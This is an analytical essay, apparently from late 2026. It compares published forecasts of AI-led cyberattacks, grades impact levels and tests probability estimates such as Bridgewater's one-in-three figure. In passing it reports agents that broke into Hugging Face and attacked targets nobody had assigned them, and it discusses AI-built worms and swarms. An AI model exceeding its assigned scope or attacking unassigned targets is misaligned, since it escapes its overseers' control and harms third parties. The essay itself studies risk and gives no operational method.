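A small firm often has work that people can do by hand, but little money and nobody to repair its computers. When someone set a refrigeration unit at an Athens butcher's to 150°C, the staff noticed at the start of their shift, a technician regained control within two hours, and the meat survived. A Belgian butcher lost about €15,000 worth of meat. Ransomware can be much worse for a firm without backups, because it may lose its accounts and orders for good. The fourth premise is probably true for small firms, and cheap agents would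 raise the number of victims more than the harm to each.

Large firms can lose a lot without stopping. Carrefour's 15 affected shops were about 2% of its 700 in Belgium, according to International Business Times UK's *Supermarket Freezers Hit 50°C in Europe-Wide Cyber-Attack*. Based on figures in CSIS's *Who Pays?*, the credit company Equifax faced at least $1.8 billion in immediate costs, settlements and required security work after a data breach, although data theft is only level 1. Large firms do stop when attackers reach a central system that all their sites depend on, or when managers switch that system off as a precaution, as JLR's did. The premise holds for some large firms, mostly those that have centralised their work and cannot rebuild quickly.

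A government agency that mainly handles records and payments is as easy to stop as an office business of the same size, and a gang stopped Costa Rica's finance ministry. An agency has some advantages over a company because it won't go bankrupt and can often postpone deadlines. Emergency services can't postpone their work, so people may die if a dispatch system is down for even a few hours. Ordinary ransomware gangs can easily reach Level 3, and AI agents only need to do what those gangs already do.

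Stopping a national government takes far more. When American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Caracas lost power because someone had manipulated the grid's control systems, according to Georgia Tech. A powerful state carried out that cyberattack to support a military operation, and soldiers rather than the blackout removed the president.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, told the Financial Times that his reasonable worst case was an accidental, AI-assisted attack that got out of control, like a much stronger WannaCry or NotPetya. He described ambulances turning back, schools unable to pay bills and shops unable to take payments. This would be a terrible level 4 event, but ministers could still give orders and police could still follow them.

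Even GovAI's blackout would leave more than two-thirds of Americans with power. It might still seriously impair the federal government, and CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* identifies gaps in how the government would direct its response to an attack on several sectors at once. To reach level 5, the attackers would also have to disable backup generators and separate military networks, stop officials from working on paper, and keep this up for weeks. Such a collapse is more likely in a small country with one power company and one central payment system than in the United States, because attackers would need far fewer successful break-ins.

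## How likely and how soon: the published estimates compared

Most published forecasts about AI cyberattacks in 2026 predict something smaller than the collapse of a state, and few specify what outcome would make them correct. Only one of the nine forecasts compared below includes a probability, and it does not define the attack that the probability refers to.

### What people predicted

Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026) reported in February, well before the Five Eyes statement, that former officials and leading security experts agreed a major attack was coming. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that an attack on an unprecedented scale was "assured", perhaps in one year or in five. Other former officials thought a series of smaller attacks could be just as dangerous if it shut down companies or wiped data as never before.

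In late March, Axios reported two warnings about unreleased models. According to NDTV, an unnamed source said a major attack could come in 2026 and that businesses were the most vulnerable targets. Anthropic had also privately told officials that Mythos would make large attacks more likely that year. Mike Allen of Axios later asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about a "world-shaking cyberattack" in 2026. Altman called it "totally possible", according to The Western Journal's *Devastating Bioweapons, Massive Cyber Attacks*.

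On 27 August, more than 100 companies signed an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They wrote that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. This is an event forecast because it concerns attacks and not only models, but the companies did not say how to measure "far more".

Insiders at AI companies came closest to predicting that level 4 would happen by a specific date. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*, Axios reported in October that many of them expected a catastrophic AI event within 6 to 12 months. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that knocked out financial services, internet access, or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company does not treat such scenarios as inevitable.

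Axios interviewed more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and security for *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). All of them expected constant and highly disruptive attacks over the next 18 months.

The table also includes two forecasts discussed below, one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one by Bridgewater. Where a forecaster gave a period rather than a date, the deadline runs from publication.

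| Forecaster, 2026 | Outcome | Deadline | Probability | Stated evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayden, early in the year | Attack on an unprecedented scale | None | "Assured" | His own judgement | Event |
| Unnamed source, March | Major attack | End of 2026 | "Could" | Coming models | Event |
| Anthropic, March | Large attacks more likely | End of 2026 | None | Mythos's abilities | Event |
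| Altman, spring | "World-shaking" attack | End of 2026 | "Totally possible" | None | Event |
| Over 100 companies, 27 August | Far more AI-enabled attacks | "Coming months" | None | Better models, old weaknesses | Event |
| Amodei, 12 September | Swarm able to take over the internet | March to September 2027 | None | Hugging Face break-in, pace of progress | Capability |
| AI company insiders, October | Catastrophic event, probably a cyberattack | April to October 2027 | "Many" expect it | None reported | Event |
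| Bridgewater, 13 November | Economically destabilising attack | November 2027 | One in three | Counts of incidents and exploits | Event |
| Over 50 leaders, 22 November | Constant, highly disruptive attacks | May 2028 | None, but unanimous | Private intelligence, AI's abilities | Event |

Altman, Amodei and the unnamed source said only that something could happen. Their claims would be false only if it were impossible, which nobody can check.

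The 50 leaders were unanimous, but about a weak claim, since criminals already attack businesses constantly. The best case they described was regular outages in which people might lose bank access or air travel for a day, and both had happened by accident earlier that month. They expected botched upgrades to cause some of the outages, so part of their forecast isn't about attackers. They also expected limits to the damage. ot.gr reports that a successful attack on the American grid would probably stay regional, because thousands of separate utilities run it. According to Inc. Russia, which also summarised the Axios article, probably only a national government could black out a whole region.

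The forecasts in the table's nine rows are also less independent than they look. VandeHei and Allen quote Bridgewater. The insiders at AI companies had presumably read Amodei, and most of the 50 leaders probably see the same briefings.

### What Amodei wrote about a swarm

Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes his "worry" that in 6 to 12 months an AI swarm could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers that obey one controller. He added that this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Headlines such as NDTV's *'AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months'* were close to his words.

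The headlines omitted his conditions. He was writing about a swarm like the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable and with a similar tendency to attack targets nobody had given it. He also assumed that AI progress would keep accelerating. He forecast what such a swarm could do, without predicting that one would get loose, and the forecast period begins in March 2027.

*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) gives several security experts' reasons for doubting the CEO's forecast. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to the cost. An ordinary botnet runs on its victims' devices almost for free, while a swarm of AI agents needs AI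 models and the computers to run them. The provider of a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and an attacker who uses an open model has to pay for the computing.

Lee's objection is good but not decisive, because attackers can use stolen accounts that somebody else pays for. The agents that Amazon's decoys recorded in October were looking for passwords to commercial AI services. A provider can still close a stolen account, but only after noticing the theft.

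Other experts told Sabin that a swarm could do enormous damage without taking over everything. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, said it would only need to compromise a few widely used software suppliers. Researchers at a firm called Calif had used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on the messaging app WeChat and spread to each account's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. Spreading without a click is one part of the "elite exploit" that Halstead and Righetti consider the main bottleneck for a destructive worm. But Calif's worm took over accounts in one app, which gives an attacker far less control than taking over the computers that run it.

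Taken literally, Amodei's forecast is probably wrong, because "the entire internet" includes many isolated and well-defended machines. A botnet of tens of millions of computers, run by AI agents, is much more plausible. It would not necessarily stop anyone's work, since the owners of hijacked computers often keep using them without noticing. Most victims might therefore stay at level 1 until the controller decided to do something worse.

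### Bridgewater's one in three

According to Attar and Habib, Bridgewater invests as if an "economically destabilizing" attack had a one-in-three chance of happening within a year. To compare this with forecasts over other periods, suppose the risk is the same at every moment. If the chance over one year is *p*, the chance over *t* years is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*. With *p* at one third, this gives:

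- about 3% over one month;
- about 18% over six months;
- about 46% over the 18 months that the 50 leaders were asked to think about.

Attar and Habib think attacks are growing exponentially, so they expect the risk to rise over time. If attacks of this kind were twice as frequent in the second half of the year as in the first, the chance of one in the first six months would be about 13%, instead of the 18% implied by a constant risk. In both cases, the few weeks without such an attack between the forecast and early December are little evidence against the forecast.

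The larger problem is that "destabilizing" could describe attacks of very different sizes. JLR's shutdown took 0.17 percentage points off Britain's GDP for a month, and if that counts, Bridgewater's estimate of one in three might be too low. If the attack has to cost as much as NotPetya, roughly $10 billion, there has been about one in the past ten years. That implies a chance of about 10% in any given year, so Bridgewater would be expecting such attacks at about four times the historical rate. No attack has ever cost $100 billion, so if that were the threshold, one in three would be a very bold claim. Attar and Habib's estimate also includes attacks in which AI plays no part, although their argument is about AI.

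The figure could include a safety margin, because a fund can manage money using a probability that differs from its best estimate. Preparing for an attack may cost little compared with being unprepared, and Attar and Habib argue that investors who wait until the damage is obvious will act too late.

A probability of 15 to 25% seems easier to defend for an attack as costly as NotPetya within a year of November 2026, with or without AI. This range is well above the historical rate because agents are cheap and attackers are probably exploiting flaws faster. It is below one in three because no AI-led attack has clearly reached even level 3. The range is a rough judgement, and someone who gives more weight to the rise in attacks since September could reasonably go higher.

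Forecasts like this would be much easier to check if they had a clear rule for deciding the outcome. For example, a forecaster could estimate the probability that the Cyber Monitoring Centre will put an attack in category 5 before the end of 2027. This covers only Britain, but the threshold is public and someone other than the forecaster judges whether an attack has met it. The forecaster could also estimate the probability that a government will say publicly that AI agents led the attack.

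### What happens when the premises are multiplied

Another way to get a probability is to estimate each of the four premises separately and multiply the results. One claim to test this way is that, within a year, AI agents will halt operations at dozens of unrelated companies in the same week. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 0.9 chance that models can carry out such attacks, a 0.8 chance that somebody willing has access to them, a 0.5 chance that defenders fail to close the gaps, and a 0.3 chance that enough of the break-ins halt operations. The product is about 0.11.

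Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if each is the chance that its premise is true given that the earlier premises are true. The 0.5, for instance, must be the chance that defenders fail against willing attackers who already have capable models. People tend to estimate each premise separately, which gives a wrong answer if the premises are linked.

Suppose nobody knows whether companies are generally fragile or robust, and each is equally likely. The last two premises have chances of 0.8 and 0.5 if companies are fragile, and 0.2 and 0.1 if they are robust. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.3, but the two premises tend to be true together. The chance that both are true is (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.21, compared with 0.15 from multiplying the averages. This raises the total from 11% to 15%.

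Links between the premises can also lower the overall probability. If the first premise is true, an alarming new model may lead developers to restrict access and companies to patch their software, which would make the next two premises less likely.

Repeated attempts matter more. If one campaign has an 11% chance of success and attackers run ten independent campaigns in a year, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.89^10, or about 69%. But the campaigns aren't independent, because all ten fail if the models aren't capable enough or if nobody willing to attack has access to them. If the first two premises apply to the whole world and only the last two vary between campaigns, the chance is 0.72 × (1 − 0.85^10), or about 58%. More campaigns can't raise it above 72%, which is the chance that the first two premises both hold.

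The same four numbers have now produced 11%, 15%, 58% and 69%, depending on how the premises are linked and how many attempts there are. Multiplying premises helps show where two people disagree, but the result varies so much that it shouldn't count as a separate estimate.

### What the forecasters know and what they gain

Many of the forecasters have evidence that outsiders don't. AI developers can test models months before release and see what their customers try to do with them. Officials see intelligence on foreign hackers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the NSA to work on offensive AI operations. If so, Anthropic may know more about real attacks than a software company normally would. Warnings from Anthropic and the NSA would also rest partly on the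 same experience, so they shouldn't count as two separate confirmations.

Secret evidence deserves the most weight when the forecast based on it is specific. Someone who had seen a foreign state preparing an attack could give a rough date or name a sector at risk. But a well-informed person who had read only the public test results would also have written "in the coming months."

Several of the forecasters also gain from alarm. The signatories of the August letter included security vendors, banks and insurers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). They ask governments to fund cyber defence and everyone to put capable AI in defenders' hands, and some of them sell that kind of defence. So does Booz Allen, whose chief executive, Horacio Rozanski, told Axios that the November outages were the "fog before the war".

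Amodei's interests are more mixed. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked for mandatory independent testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and said that Anthropic would put substantial money behind its proposals. Such rules could burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic, but they would also bind Anthropic. In September he asked the whole industry to slow down, which would be odd if he only wanted to sell more of his product. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) notes that some critics had dismissed earlier warnings as hype.

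Readers tend to forget that other people gain from calm. A company that admits to a serious break-in may lose customers, and governments don't want a panic. *Former acting head of CISA explains recent disruptions* (Brest, 2026) reports that in November the Trump administration was trying to calm people after the outages. Officials were probably telling the truth in their denials, but they would have had a motive to sound reassuring either way. Greg Notch of the security company Expel, who called the malicious swarm "far-fetched", sells the kind of defence that a radically new type of attack might make obsolete. Meta and xAI did not sign the August letter, as ynet pointed out, but companies can have many reasons not to sign.

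These interests are a reason to give less weight to how confident either side sounds. They don't show who is right, and the measurements described earlier are better evidence than anyone's motives.

### The record of earlier warnings

In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then the American defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. He described attackers derailing trains carrying dangerous chemicals, contaminating city water supplies, and shutting down the power grid across large parts of the country. He also wanted Congress to pass a cyber security law that the Senate had blocked two months earlier. He gave no date, and no such attack has happened in the United States in the 14 years since.

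That record counts against high estimates more than against moderate ones. If the chance of an attack had been 20% every year, the chance of 14 years without one would be 0.8^14, or about 4%. At 10% a year it would be about 23%, so 14 years without an attack would not be especially surprising. And if AI agents have changed what attackers can do, the years before 2025 are a poor guide to 2027.

Something similar happened when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Western officials told companies to prepare for Russian cyberattacks. Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems across Europe on the first day, but the crippling attacks on Western infrastructure that many people feared did not follow.

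More modest forecasts, which did not predict a catastrophe, have done better. In May 2025 the British NCSC judged that attackers would exploit new flaws faster, and Bridgewater's figures support this. It also judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, and nothing publicly known has yet refuted that.

People who issue warnings can fairly reply that a warning may look foolish because it worked, since people who heed it repair their systems and the attack then fails or never happens. In the late 1990s, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people concluded that the danger had never been real, although the repairs had fixed many real faults.

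The reply can excuse any failed prediction. One way to test it is to look at those who ignored the warning. Some countries, such as Italy, prepared much less for the year 2000 bug and also had few serious failures, which suggests that part of the spending was unnecessary, though these countries may also have benefited from software that others had repaired. After the June statement, large software makers and cloud companies had the means to react quickly, while many small firms probably changed very little. If defence prevented a disaster, AI-led attacks should be stopping some of those small firms. Up to September, Orange had found no AI-led attack among its 7,500 extortion cases, so the reply has little support for that period. It may become more convincing if the autumn's attacks turn out to have stopped many unprepared firms and few prepared ones.

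A warning can also seem to come true because people acted on it. When the NSA patched urgently in November, it lost one of its own networks for three days, and many observers blamed AI hackers for that week's failures.

### The June warning in early December 2026

The agencies' timeline forecast a capability, and on the mildest reading that forecast has come true. Within six months of the statement, OpenAI had given a model its "Critical" grade for the first time, and Astra had compromised AISI's hardest test network in every run it completed. The strongest reading is that attack and defence will both be wholly different before 2027, and on that reading the forecast is failing. Attackers still mostly rely on leaked passwords and missing updates, and most organisations still take weeks or months to patch.

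The only event the agencies forecast outright was that breaches would occur, which nobody doubted. Robinson correctly expected vulnerabilities and incidents to increase significantly. Submissions to the public register of flaws have surged, and the NCSC and Bridgewater both report more attacks. October had so many incidents that security professionals called it "Black October".

The claim in the headlines, that AI able to take down businesses and governments was months away, needs a separate score for each level:

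| Level | Have AI agents shown the capability? | Has an AI-led attack done it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, breach | Yes, before June | Yes, many times |
| 2, one service out | Yes | Probably, though the AI's exact role is unclear |
| 3, one organisation stopped | On test networks without active defenders | Not confirmed |
| 4, many organisations stopped | No, though some of the parts exist | No known case |
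| 5, a state unable to function | No | No |

The evidence for level 2 improved at the end of November. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that attackers had used AI tools in an attack that disrupted services at the Department for Work and Pensions, according to TRT Haber's *Dünya genelinde kamu kurumları siber saldırıların hedefinde*. Canada temporarily closed its online system for issuing export permits after finding a breach there on 25 November. The Canadian government suspected that AI tools were used in recent intrusions into its networks, but apparently did not tie them to that breach. Burnham's statement is more useful because he named a victim and an effect, but "used AI tools" could mean anything from a better phishing email to an agent that ran the whole attack.

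At level 3, hackers did stop organisations in 2026, but they were already doing so before the warning. In February, ransomware took the University of Mississippi Medical Center's systems offline. Its hospitals stayed open, but its clinics took nine days to return to normal, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 10 Cyber-Attacks of 2026*. Nothing suggests that AI led that attack. Counting every stoppage after June as a success for the forecast would therefore wrongly attribute ordinary crime to AI.

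The attacks on supermarket freezers came closest to level 4 in the number of sites affected. Infosecurity Magazine reports that French authorities have since blamed Iranian groups for the first wave, which hit 700 French shops. But the shops lost their refrigeration, not their whole business, and there is still no evidence that AI was involved. The American disruptions in November had no common campaign behind them. IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* (2026) lists separate cyber incidents, software bugs and failed maintenance at hospitals, airlines, banks and universities.

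After less than six months, it is too early to judge the headlines wrong, because they had no deadline and "not years" most naturally means by about the middle of 2027. The forecasts that end with 2026 have less time left. No "world-shaking" attack had happened by early December, but the unnamed source's "major attack" arguably had, if ruined food in hundreds of shops counts as major.
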